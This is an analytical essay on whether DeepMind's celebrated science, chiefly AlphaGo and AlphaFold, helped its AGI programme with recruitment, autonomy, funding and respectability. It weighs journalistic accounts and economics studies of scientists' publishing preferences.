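# DeepMind's prestige science as a recruiting tool and reputational cover for its AGI programme

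## DeepMind, its goal of general AI, and the charge against its science

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. It became Google DeepMind in April 2023, when it merged with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group. It builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Outside the industry, it is better known for two other systems: AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hassabis ran the laboratory until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

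The founders had a bigger goal than Go or proteins. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, their stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In practice, that meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can.

Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it, and Ben Goertzel took it as the title of a book. That history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper that says the field still has no clear way to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". In 2023, DeepMind's researchers had proposed a series of levels that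 grade a system on both how capable and how general it is. The differences hardly matter here, because neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold counts as AGI under any of these definitions. AlphaGo only plays Go, and AlphaFold, though very useful to biologists, can't do unrelated tasks such as holding a conversation. It is therefore fair to ask why a laboratory whose goal is general intelligence became famous for narrow systems.

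In 2010, building general AI was an almost embarrassing goal. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist who has written a book on DeepMind and its rival OpenAI, told the podcast Keen On America in November 2024 that a scientist who raised AGI back then was liable to be "laughed out of the room". In a memo to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published on the day of the merger, Hassabis similarly recalled that many people then thought general AI was a "farfetched science fiction technology".

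### What the outside world could see

AI researchers mostly publish at their own conferences, where other AI researchers judge the work, often by scores on tests that mean little to anyone else. *Nature*, by contrast, covers all the sciences, its editors reject most submissions, and newspapers follow it every week. A Nobel Prize carries even more prestige, and is familiar even to an Alphabet director or government minister who couldn't assess a machine learning paper. There is no Nobel for computing, so DeepMind could win one only by doing something that scientists in another field thought important.

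However, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), honoured Hassabis and Jumper only "for protein structure prediction". It did not judge whether anyone should build AGI, or whether Google should be the one to do it. If the prize made the AGI programme look better, people must have extended their admiration for the protein research to that programme.

The main results, in order:

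- **December 2013:** a single learning method masters several Atari video games from the screen image; *Nature* publishes a fuller version in February 2015.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
- **December 2017:** AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, teaches itself chess by self-play and beats the strongest existing program.
- **December 2018:** the first AlphaFold comes top in CASP, a recurring blind test of protein-structure prediction.
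- **January 2019:** AlphaStar beats professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, under restricted conditions.
- **November 2020:** AlphaFold 2 wins CASP by a wide margin, with many predictions close to laboratory accuracy.
- **October 2024:** Hassabis and Jumper share the chemistry Nobel with David Baker of the University of Washington.

Only the Atari work came before the sale to Google. Google has never disclosed what it paid. Three people told Dastin (2025) that the price was around $650 million, as reported in *Google’s top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the “prosaic”*, a Reuters investigation. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, gave £400 million, or $658 million, at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. A reviewer of Mallaby's book, in The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, marvels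 that Google paid so much for a firm that had not "done anything of note". That is unfair to the Atari program, which had impressed people in the field. But whatever AlphaGo and AlphaFold later won for DeepMind, they came too late to affect the purchase price or the freedoms that the founders negotiated as part of the deal.

### Four claims, each in two versions

Critics say that DeepMind's celebrated science served its AGI programme in four ways that had little to do with science. They say it attracted researchers, won DeepMind freedom from Google's management, brought in money from Google, and made the pursuit of AGI look respectable.

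Each claim has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that the science had this effect, whether or not anybody meant it to. The strong version is that people at DeepMind chose the problems, or publicised the results, in order to produce the effect. People often conflate the two, and they shouldn't. Famous work nearly always brings recruits and money to whoever did it, so evidence of the effect is almost no evidence of a plan. Nor would the absence of the effect rule out a plan, since plans can fail.

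Intention is also hard to establish because an honest scientist and a shrewd operator would have done many of the same things. The AlphaGo match is an example. Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that games were "the perfect proving ground" for new algorithms. Mallaby says DeepMind put up a $1 million prize and set out to "cleverly stage it with all the media they can find". Both accounts can be true, but testing an algorithm doesn't require a $1 million prize, so the prize is better evidence of motive than the choice of Go. The useful evidence on intention is mostly decisions that made sense for one purpose and not the other, or documents in which people gave their reasons at the time.

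The claim that DeepMind's prestige science helped it recruit needs researchers who say they joined or stayed because of that work, or a rise in applications after a big result. Staff who came for the salary would count against it, as would the many who came before DeepMind had any famous results. By Olson's account, DeepMind had already hired many of the best specialists in deep learning (the neural-network methods behind modern AI) before its sale to Google, and it sold partly because larger companies were offering them two or three times their pay. Those people came for the AGI mission and to work with one another, at a time when supposedly few people took AGI seriously. To show that DeepMind intended its science to attract recruits, one would need hiring plans or a record of somebody picking a project because recruits would like it.

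To show that a scientific success won DeepMind more autonomy, we would need evidence that Google then granted something it had previously refused, and that its executives gave the success as a reason. Freedoms already in the 2014 contract don't count. Nor do favours from Larry Page, Google's co-founder, whose father had studied neural networks and who, by Hodson's account, sympathised with Hassabis from the start. The claim that DeepMind intended to use its successes this way has more support, since its leaders spent years seeking more independence from Google and fame would obviously be useful for that.

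DeepMind lost money for years and Google kept paying. That alone is little evidence that DeepMind's scientific fame protected its funding, because Google had other reasons to pay, among them the use of DeepMind's technology in its own products and the fear that the researchers would go to a competitor. A better test is to compare DeepMind with loss-making parts of Alphabet (the holding company that has owned Google since 2015) that had no such fame. Hodson mentions Google Fiber, an internet service that Alphabet put on hold when it became clear how long the returns would take. But that is only one case, and an internet provider isn't much like an AI laboratory. Budget papers that cite a scientific result as grounds for more money would show that the science helped DeepMind get funding, and papers in which its managers planned to use the result that way would show that they intended this.

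**Respectability.** This is the claim people care about most and the hardest of the four to test. Good evidence for the effect would be officials or journalists who move from praising AlphaFold to approving of AGI, or who go easier on DeepMind than on laboratories with no Nobel. Two things count against it. AGI became a mainstream subject largely through ChatGPT, which came from OpenAI, a company with no protein-folding work behind it. Prizes also attract scrutiny as well as praise. *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over AI research* (Reuters, 2024) describes an argument the 2024 awards set off about Big Tech's influence on research. Evidence of intention would be somebody at DeepMind proposing the science as a way to make AGI more palatable. The nearest thing in print is Hodson's remark that DeepMind managed its publications carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect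 of AGI, but that describes holding work back rather than using admired work for cover.

### The witnesses

Almost everything the public knows about motives inside DeepMind comes from journalists, and the journalists rely heavily on people who wouldn't give their names.

Hodson comes closest to making the whole case. He spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis turned down repeated requests for an interview. Hodson's article predates AlphaFold 2, the merger and the Nobel, so it doesn't cover the period when the science was most famous.

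Dastin interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of others around Alphabet and the industry. Most are anonymous here too, but the article usually gives the number of people behind an assertion. Three say that Hassabis made a Nobel one of the company's business objectives; Google replied that a Nobel "has never been an end in itself". The article's sources mostly fault Hassabis for putting lofty research ahead of Google's profits. That complaint is awkward for critics who see the science as a way to please the parent company, since many people around that company were unhappy with it.

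Mallaby had the best access for his biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). He spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred other people, including, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the estranged co-founder Suleyman. He likes his subject. Hassabis's goal, he writes in a line quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". A biographer can't really know that, and Mallaby's main source on this point is Hassabis himself. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a hostile review, notes that in the book Suleyman is dismayed at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of staff. The review also dismisses AlphaFold for having discovered no proteins, but the program's job is to predict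 the shapes of proteins that biologists already know about. By contrast, The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* calls the book "no hagiography", and Mallaby did include a chapter, which Hassabis disliked, on the attempts to leave Google. A friendlier reviewer, at Digitopoly, points out that the book gives little sense of how DeepMind's discoveries reached Google's services, which makes it harder to work out what Google was paying for.

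Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman as their ideals give way to the interests of the companies that fund them. She is good on DeepMind's culture of prestige but less careful with detail. On Keen On America she dated the sale to 2015 and said Hassabis wanted two or three Nobels; in a column that ran in the Taipei Times (2024) a few weeks earlier, she had put the number between three and five. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of deep learning by a New York Times reporter, is most useful on the early competition for researchers. It came out before the Nobel and ChatGPT. When the prize was announced, Metz, Lohr and McCabe (2024) wrote in *Cautious Optimism* that it lent "considerable prestige" to Google's pursuit of big ideas.

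| Claim | Who says it happened | Who says it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Hodson: the research programme attracted hundreds of leading experts | Dastin, but of the AI industry in general, which publishes partly to attract talent |
| Autonomy | Hodson: good publicity gave DeepMind "leverage" | Dastin: people aware of the effort say Hassabis sought new ways to make a mark in order to help the break from Google |
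| Money | Hodson, by implication: results showed DeepMind's worth while Alphabet's finance chief was watching loss-making units | Hodson: the careful unveiling of results was part of "managing up" |
| Respectability | A reviewer in UnHerd: breakthroughs, and Google's backing, wore down scepticism about a company with an "outlandish" aim. Olson, in the Taipei Times: the Nobel may obscure concerns about AI | The UnHerd reviewer, but of Hassabis's public persona more than of the science |

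Nobody in the table makes all four claims. Hodson makes three, and the reputation he discusses is Google's, at a time when the company was accused of invading privacy and spreading fake news. Critics have assembled the full charge from several writers who disagree with one another. Olson warns that the Nobel could distract from the dangers of AI, yet she sees no "malintent" in Hassabis. Mallaby describes the stagecraft in Seoul with relish but thinks the man behind it wants enlightenment. Critics can legitimately quote both in support of the charge, but they are then using the writers' facts against the writers' own conclusions, so those facts have to support the charge on their own.

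## How DeepMind chose its problems and presented the results

DeepMind's leaders have often explained how they choose scientific problems. The fullest account is in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview that James Manyika, a senior Google executive, conducted for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Hassabis looks for three things. Solving the problem should mean searching through far too many combinations for a computer to check one at a time. There should be enough data for a program to learn which combinations are plausible, or a simulator that can produce more data. There should also be a clear objective, meaning a number that the program can try to raise or lower.

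Go meets all of these conditions. It has about 10^170 possible positions, and the objective is to win. The rules are a perfect simulator, because a program can play as many games against itself as its owners can afford to run, and the rules always determine who won.

Proteins fit nearly as well. A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape strongly influences what the protein does in the body. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) put the number of shapes a typical chain could take at around 10^300. Biologists had spent decades measuring real structures and had placed about 170,000 in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The objective is to predict atom positions that are as close as possible to the measured ones.

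Those conditions only establish that AI might work on a problem. To decide whether the problem is worth the trouble, Hassabis asks whether it is a "root node", meaning one whose solution would open up whole new branches of research. Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science programme, wants only problems that scientists broadly agree won't yield to traditional methods within a decade (*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, 2026). *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay by DeepMind staff, recommends problems that produce intermediate results, because a team working on something too hard can't tell whether it is making progress. When a problem looks suitable but the data or methods aren't ready, DeepMind puts it aside for later. Hassabis first heard about protein folding as a student, from a friend who was obsessed with it.

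All of these accounts date from after AlphaFold's success, and it's easy to find principles in hindsight. But Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, a Times Magazine profile of Hassabis, had already likened protein folding to chess and Go, because each involves finding the right path through many possible combinations. The criteria also seem to have made a real difference to which problems DeepMind left alone. Hassabis told Manyika that questions about time, gravity and consciousness have obsessed him since childhood, and he would probably have started with those if he had been choosing only by glory. Nobody has a dataset for the nature of time, or a way of scoring answers to it, and DeepMind made its name on other problems.

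The same criteria also pick out problems that make good public events. Newspapers can report the score that a program is built to maximise. A contest has a winner and a known date, and readers can follow it without understanding neural networks. A problem that has defeated experts for fifty years needs little build-up, and if it is a root node, journalists can explain why it matters.

DeepMind's choice of problems that could be scored is poor evidence about its motives, because a learning program needs a score whether or not the results are publicized. What DeepMind did with the results is more informative.

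### AlphaGo: a paper, then a match

DeepMind presented AlphaGo to scientists first, then to everyone else. Silver, Huang and colleagues described the method in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published in *Nature* in January 2016. One neural network suggested promising moves. It learned from records of human games, then improved by playing against itself. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined the two in a search that looked ahead only along promising lines of play, so it could ignore nearly all of the 10^170 possible positions.

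Silver and his colleagues also reported that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. The match had taken place the previous October, in what PBS called a secret tournament, and DeepMind said nothing about it until late January. Scientists normally keep quiet until a journal publishes their work, and the delay meant that referees had checked the work before the public heard of it.

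The match in Seoul followed in March. The paper had left open whether AlphaGo could beat a top player, since Fan was a professional but nowhere near the top of the game. Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles. Playing him was also a risk, because many Go professionals expected him to win, and AlphaGo did lose the fourth game. DeepMind had held the Fan match behind closed doors and could have done the same with Lee, but it streamed every game live on YouTube with expert commentary. More than 100,000 people watched the first game on YouTube, according to International Business Times' *DeepMind's AI Program AlphaGo Beats Go World Champion Lee Se-dol*.

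The match had a $1 million prize, which DeepMind said beforehand it would give away if AlphaGo won. AlphaGo won, and American Go E-Journal's *AGA, AGF, KBA and EGF Share in Google's AlphaGo Prize Money* (2016) lists $450,000 for UNICEF UK and other grants to the children's coding charity Code Club and to Go associations in America, Europe and Korea. A person familiar with DeepMind's internal finances told Dastin, for his Reuters investigation, that Hassabis had promised the prize without securing Google's approval. Google paid, but some of Alphabet's finance staff were unhappy about having to scramble to send the funds.

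That story depends on one anonymous person. If it's true, it suggests that the showmanship came from DeepMind and Google's management went along with it, rather than Google ordering a spectacle to improve its image. Google did join in once the match was under way. Its report, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called the result a major milestone that had come a decade earlier than many predicted.

Greg Kohs directed *AlphaGo*, a 2017 feature-length documentary about the match. He told McClanahan, of the website Ain't It Cool News, that he first met Hassabis through making it. The film ran on Netflix and is now free on YouTube, so people who don't read *Nature* could watch a champion struggle to understand the program that had beaten him.

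### AlphaFold: two rounds of a blind test

By several accounts, Hassabis settled on proteins while he was still in Seoul. Fortune (2020) describes a walk at night on which he raised the idea with David Silver, the leader of the AlphaGo team. The Wire's review of Mallaby's biography also places Hassabis on a Seoul street at midnight, saying that protein folding was now within reach. The timing is consistent with a desire for publicity, since he made the choice in the same week that he learned how much attention a famous problem can bring. It is also consistent with a scientific motive, because he had known about protein folding since his student days and beating Lee was the best evidence yet that DeepMind's methods could handle an enormous search.

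DeepMind tested AlphaFold in a contest that biologists already ran. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994, and it runs every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet released. They send teams only the amino acid sequences, so the teams can't tune their programs to the answers. The teams send back predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements. DeepMind had picked the opponent, the venue and the prize for the Go match, but it had no such control over CASP.

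The first AlphaFold entered CASP in 2018 and won. Senior and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2020 that it produced good models for 24 of 43 targets in the hardest category, where no known structure is similar enough to copy. The next best group managed 14. But experimenters couldn't rely on any of the programs, and Kohli now says that the 2018 system "was not sufficiently accurate to be scientifically useful".

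John Jumper's team then rebuilt the system almost from scratch. AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020, and its median score was 92.4 out of 100 on CASP's main measure, which is roughly the share of a protein's amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. In July 2021, Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said that predictions had to be accurate to within about one ångström, the width of an atom, to be useful to experimenters. Only AlphaFold 2 met that standard, which makes this win much more important than the one in 2018.

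DeepMind slightly overstated the result. Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the prediction problem, but Hassabis's lecture slide had the organisers declaring "the problem solved!" In August 2026, Moult told Scientific American that "a whole string" of related problems remains open (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). For instance, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

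This time the publicity came before the paper. DeepMind announced the CASP result on 30 November 2020, and Fortune ran its account of the long effort behind it the same day. The full method and the code didn't appear until the following July. Until then, other scientists knew how well AlphaFold 2 worked but had only an outline of how. David Baker's group used what DeepMind had made public to build its own program, which it published at the same time as DeepMind's paper. CASP's assessors, not DeepMind, produced the scores, so there was less reason for the suspicion that an announcement so far ahead of a paper would normally raise.

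A week after the methods paper, *Nature* published another from DeepMind, with predicted structures for nearly every human protein. DeepMind released these in a free public database built with the European Bioinformatics Institute. It started with about 350,000 structures and grew within a year to more than 200 million, covering almost every protein known to science. Griffin and colleagues point out that measuring a single structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost around $100,000. By late 2024 more than two million people had used the database, and Kohli now puts the number above three million.

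The database doesn't look like a publicity stunt, since DeepMind already had its headlines by December 2020 and Google earned little from giving the predictions away. But it surely helped DeepMind's standing by giving biologists everywhere a reason to use and cite AlphaFold. They had cited it more than 30,000 times by the time of the Nobel lecture. If DeepMind had won CASP and kept the program to itself, the Nobel committee would have had a much weaker case for rewarding it.

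### *The Thinking Game*

Kohs's next film about DeepMind, *The Thinking Game*, opened at the Tribeca Festival in June 2024, four months before the Nobel. He filmed it over five years, and Dastin describes it as company-sponsored. Google put it on DeepMind's YouTube channel for free in November 2025 to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. The film follows Hassabis from his childhood chess tournaments through the Go match to the moment the AlphaFold team learned it had succeeded.

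Reviewers disagreed about whether *The Thinking Game* was propaganda. Next Best Picture's reviewer gave the film two out of ten and complained that films of this kind "play like advertisements", noting that critics of AI get only a few snippets of screen time while Hassabis and his colleagues reassure the viewer. Mansel Stimpson of Film Review Daily was much kinder, calling it "an honest account that never descends to being propagandist". The Reviews Hub found the film engaging but called it "self-propelled".

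Stimpson's misunderstanding of the film is more revealing than his opinion of it. He writes that the aim of AlphaFold was to create artificial general intelligence "in its widest sense", and that Hassabis hoped AGI would in time predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold predicted protein structures without any AGI. The Reviews Hub makes a similar mistake when it introduces Hassabis and Jumper as the scientists behind AGI, as though AGI already existed. The hostile reviewer seems to have mistaken AlphaFold for a chatbot.

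Three film critics are a tiny sample, and they may have been careless. But Google invites the confusion, because it marked the anniversary of a protein program with a film that it billed as the story of a team working on the mysteries of AGI. The film can create that confusion without any false statements, just by showing the goal of AGI and the narrow success with proteins together for 83 minutes. This doesn't establish that anyone planned the confusion, and a film about DeepMind could hardly leave out either subject.

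### A prize or a clean test?

Three people with knowledge of the effort told Dastin that Hassabis instructed staff to target problems so big that solving them could win a Nobel. Google replied that the prize came from doing first-rate research and was not an end in itself.

Hassabis pretty clearly wanted the prize. The Star's *Nobel prizes give Google the glow it craves* (2024), a reprint of Olson's column, reports that he told staff for years that DeepMind should win several within a decade, and said at the press conference that he had been hoping to win this time. In Whipple's profile, published two weeks after the first CASP win, he was already predicting that AI would make a breakthrough "at the Nobel prize level". He told Mallaby, in a line quoted by The Spectator, that he wouldn't have swapped the prize "for any amount of money". This makes the three anonymous accounts easy to believe.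 Google's statement doesn't really contradict them, because one can aim at a Nobel without regarding it as an end in itself.

Moult has a different explanation for the choice of protein folding. He told Scientific American that DeepMind saw a problem where it could find out clearly whether it had succeeded, and could "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". Moult helped to invent the test and had no obvious reason to flatter DeepMind. But he wasn't present when Hassabis chose the problem, so this is an informed guess. It also doesn't rule out publicity as a motive, since it includes showing the world.

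The two explanations are compatible. Thousands of problems have a clean test, and the wish for a Nobel would explain why DeepMind chose protein folding from among them. Most problems worthy of a Nobel have no agreed score, so the clean test would explain why DeepMind chose protein folding over those. Separating the two explanations requires looking at problems that offered a clean test or a possible prize, but not both.

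Dastin reports that DeepMind spent years trying to apply AI to financial trading, with more than 20 researchers and engineers on the project at one stage. Trading offers a lot of data and a very clear measure of success, which is profit. But Hassabis didn't make it a priority, which surprised some staff, and the project eventually failed. A clear measure of success was therefore not enough for him. This doesn't show that he was after a prize, however. Trading isn't a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up other areas of research. The markets also proved difficult even for DeepMind's programs, and a scientist with no interest in a Nobel Prize might still have found the work dull.

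DeepMind's other projects suggest that it did not generally choose problems to win a Nobel Prize. It has worked on faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing, and on restoring damaged Greek inscriptions, and there is no Nobel for either. By Olson's figures, only about two dozen of DeepMind's roughly 1,500 people, under 2%, were running AlphaFold when it reached its critical milestone in 2020. That small a share makes it less likely that Hassabis was reorganising the laboratory around a prize.

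The team's work after its 2018 win is more useful for ruling out a cruder motive, that DeepMind wanted only a victory to announce. It had already beaten every other group in the world and had its headlines, so it could have stopped there and avoided two more years of work and the risk of losing the title. It carried on because the program still wasn't accurate enough. Moult's explanation predicts this, but so does the Nobel one, since predictions that chemists couldn't use weren't going to win the chemistry prize.

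The end of the project is just as ambiguous. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, with some members leaving and others moving to different projects or to Isomorphic Labs. Moult wasn't surprised, as he thought DeepMind had done what it set out to do. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped to lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" But if DeepMind's goal was to pass a clean test, it had done so by November 2020, yet it kept working on AlphaFold and released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. That timing fits slightly better if the goal was a Nobel, or if it was drug discovery, since Isomorphic Labs needed a program that could predict how proteins bind to potential drugs. The Next Web suggests another reason for the break-up, that DeepMind is reorganising around the race to build language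 models, like everyone else.

The best evidence would be a list of the problems that DeepMind turned down, with reasons. If Hassabis rejected an important problem that had good data and a clear score because no prize committee would care about it, that would strongly support the three people who spoke to Dastin. If he rejected Nobel-sized problems because nobody could score the answers, Moult would look right. The wording of the business objectives that Dastin's sources describe would also help. A manager who tells scientists to find "Nobel-level" problems may only mean important ones, and Kohli's rule about problems that nobody expects to solve within a decade sets a similar standard. A target date for the prize, or a bonus that depended on it, would suggest that DeepMind wanted the prize itself.

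## How publishable science attracted researchers

A company that lets its scientists publish gives them a benefit beyond pay. Publishing lets other people use their discoveries, which many scientists care about for its own sake. Papers also credit scientists by name, which helps them get jobs, grants and the respect of their peers. Someone who spends five years at a secretive company may leave without any.

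Papers can raise a scientist's pay in industry too. If only the current employer knows how good a researcher is, other companies can't bid confidently, and the employer can pay less. In *Reveal or Conceal?*, Wu (2023) studied this problem among computer scientists with doctorates, whose conference papers let rival employers see what they can do.

A laboratory known for its publications might therefore attract people who want to publish their own work, as well as people who admire what it has already done. Critics of DeepMind tend to treat these motives as one, but the evidence that researchers came for the freedom to publish is much stronger than the evidence that they came because of the laboratory's fame.

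### What scientists will give up to publish

The economist Scott Stern tried to measure what this freedom is worth to researchers in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Companies that let researchers pursue and publish their own work may also hire better researchers, who could earn more anywhere. Simply comparing pay at these companies with pay elsewhere could therefore hide any pay cut researchers accept for this freedom.

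For example, suppose a brilliant biologist could earn $100,000 at a secretive company or $90,000 at an open one, while an ordinary biologist could earn $70,000 or $63,000. Each would earn 10% less at the open company. But if the brilliant biologist takes the open job and the ordinary one takes the secretive job, anyone surveying salaries would find the open company paying $20,000 more.

Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person, which holds ability constant. He could do this because many postdoctoral biologists receive several job offers before they accept one. He found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic posts. The finding depended on comparing each person's own offers, as one would expect if differences in ability had been hiding the lower pay.

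Later work suggests that scientists vary widely around this average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

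An employer that kept its results secret could apparently still hire scientists who don't mind, but the best scientists tend to mind more. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, based on an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, they concluded that firms trying to recruit top scientists are unlikely to succeed unless they offer opportunities to publish.

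In the 2014 study, the strongest candidates cost more to hire than others even when the job allowed publishing. For a laboratory like DeepMind, which wanted the very best people, allowing publication probably mattered less for saving on wages than for getting those people to consider the job at all.

Both surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, so respondents could say they would never give up publishing without turning down any actual pay. Stern studied real job offers, but only those made to biologists. AI researchers might behave differently, especially since some of them can now earn sums that no biologist was offered in 2004.

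### Publishing as a recruiting tool in AI

By the time of the Go match in Seoul, AI researchers seem to have taken it for granted that companies published in order to recruit. People in the field interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) understood that companies let their researchers publish partly to attract other researchers and partly to appear to be at the cutting edge. Researchers in universities and industry criticised Apple for publishing little, and often took this as a sign that its machine learning research hadn't got very far.

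Statistical evidence also supports this. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. Companies that increased their recruiting later published more, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. Successful research could lead a company to both hire and publish more, so Ahmed used differences in companies' exposure to AI, which should affect their need for AI specialists without directly affecting how much they publish.

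Ahmed also found that companies chose to publish their less commercially valuable papers, which let them attract scientists without revealing too much. DeepMind's famous work fits this pattern quite well. A rival in search or advertising could do little with a program that played Go, and AlphaFold has never been a significant source of revenue for Alphabet. But DeepMind also had scientific reasons for choosing those problems, and its work would have looked much the same if it had never thought about recruitment.

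According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, job advertisements for machine learning researchers at the biggest companies (Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) rose more than sevenfold between 2013 and 2019, yet those companies published AI papers at a roughly constant rate. If they were publishing to recruit, one might expect many more papers. Perhaps more of their research became worth keeping secret, and they would have published even less if they hadn't needed to recruit, but nobody has shown this.

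Papers also help companies find people to hire. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted work to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR makes rejected papers and referees' scores public, so Miserocchi and colleagues could compare accepted authors with similar authors whose papers scored about as well but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies, including Alphabet, by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Young researchers therefore have good reason to choose an employer that will let them keep publishing, even if they care only about their next job.

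Yet AI researchers who move to industry generally publish much less. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in American employment records. Those who permanently left universities for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who moved between academic jobs. By 2021, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million a year in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities.

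So plenty of AI researchers will accept less publishing if the pay is good enough. The figures from Akcigit and colleagues suggest that rivals could outbid DeepMind, but they can't show how much its openness was worth to recruits because they don't separate companies that encourage publishing from companies that discourage it.

### What DeepMind offered

Two of DeepMind's early recruits told Dastin that the founders asked candidates whether they wanted to "build brains". Hassabis presented the venture as closer to a science project than a business. He kept going to university lectures, often taking staff along, and later told employees that he was a scientist first and an entrepreneur second. For much of this period DeepMind had no product or revenue, but five people described to Dastin its ten-year plan to build an AI agent with the thinking power of a rodent.

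It's hard to accuse DeepMind of using respectable science to lure these people into a general AI programme, because the founders told them about that programme first. If Olson is right about the offers they were getting from larger companies, those who stayed gave up money to work as scientists, although anyone with shares in the start-up also had a financial reason to stay.

The sacrifice was much smaller once Google owned DeepMind, because a researcher could now have something like a university job backed by a technology company. Hassabis said in *The Thinking Game* that the sale had allowed DeepMind to "not deal with products, do pure research". Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article about Mallaby's biography, credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do speculative research without worrying so much about revenue.

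Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, an article for the technology news site Sifted, quotes a former employee who said, "What DeepMind did was it bought academia." The former employee said that the company hired professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities, and that the early premise was that they would only have to do research. By 2022 DeepMind was producing 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Stanford or Microsoft, according to the search start-up Zeta Alpha.

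Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a company, gave Smith a similar account under his own name. He said DeepMind hired senior engineers and researchers and asked them to "replicate an academic setting within industry", which was what it took to build things like AlphaGo and AlphaFold. In his account, the freedom of that setting attracted the people who went on to produce the famous science, which nearly reverses the critics' claim that the science attracted the people.

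The testimony about why people joined DeepMind is mostly about working conditions. Former staff talk about wanting to do research and being free to do it. Hardly anyone on record says they joined because of AlphaGo. Its televised win over Lee Sedol presumably still brought in more applications, and some of the new recruits presumably helped produce later results, but DeepMind hasn't released application figures from before and after the match.

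John Jumper is the best individual example. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he had just finished a doctorate on simulating proteins in 2017 when he heard rumours that DeepMind had secretly started working on protein structure, and he applied for a job. The Academy told this story when it awarded him the Nobel for the work his team went on to do there.

Jumper's story shows that an ambitious scientific problem can attract an outstanding recruit, but not that publications or prestige attracted him. DeepMind had published nothing on proteins in 2017, and the project was supposed to be a secret. AlphaGo may have made the rumours more exciting, but that is a guess. Jumper was also a protein specialist who came to work on proteins, so his recruitment doesn't support the view that the science served to staff the AGI programme. Critics who hold that view would need examples of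 people who were drawn in by AlphaGo or AlphaFold and then put to work on general AI.

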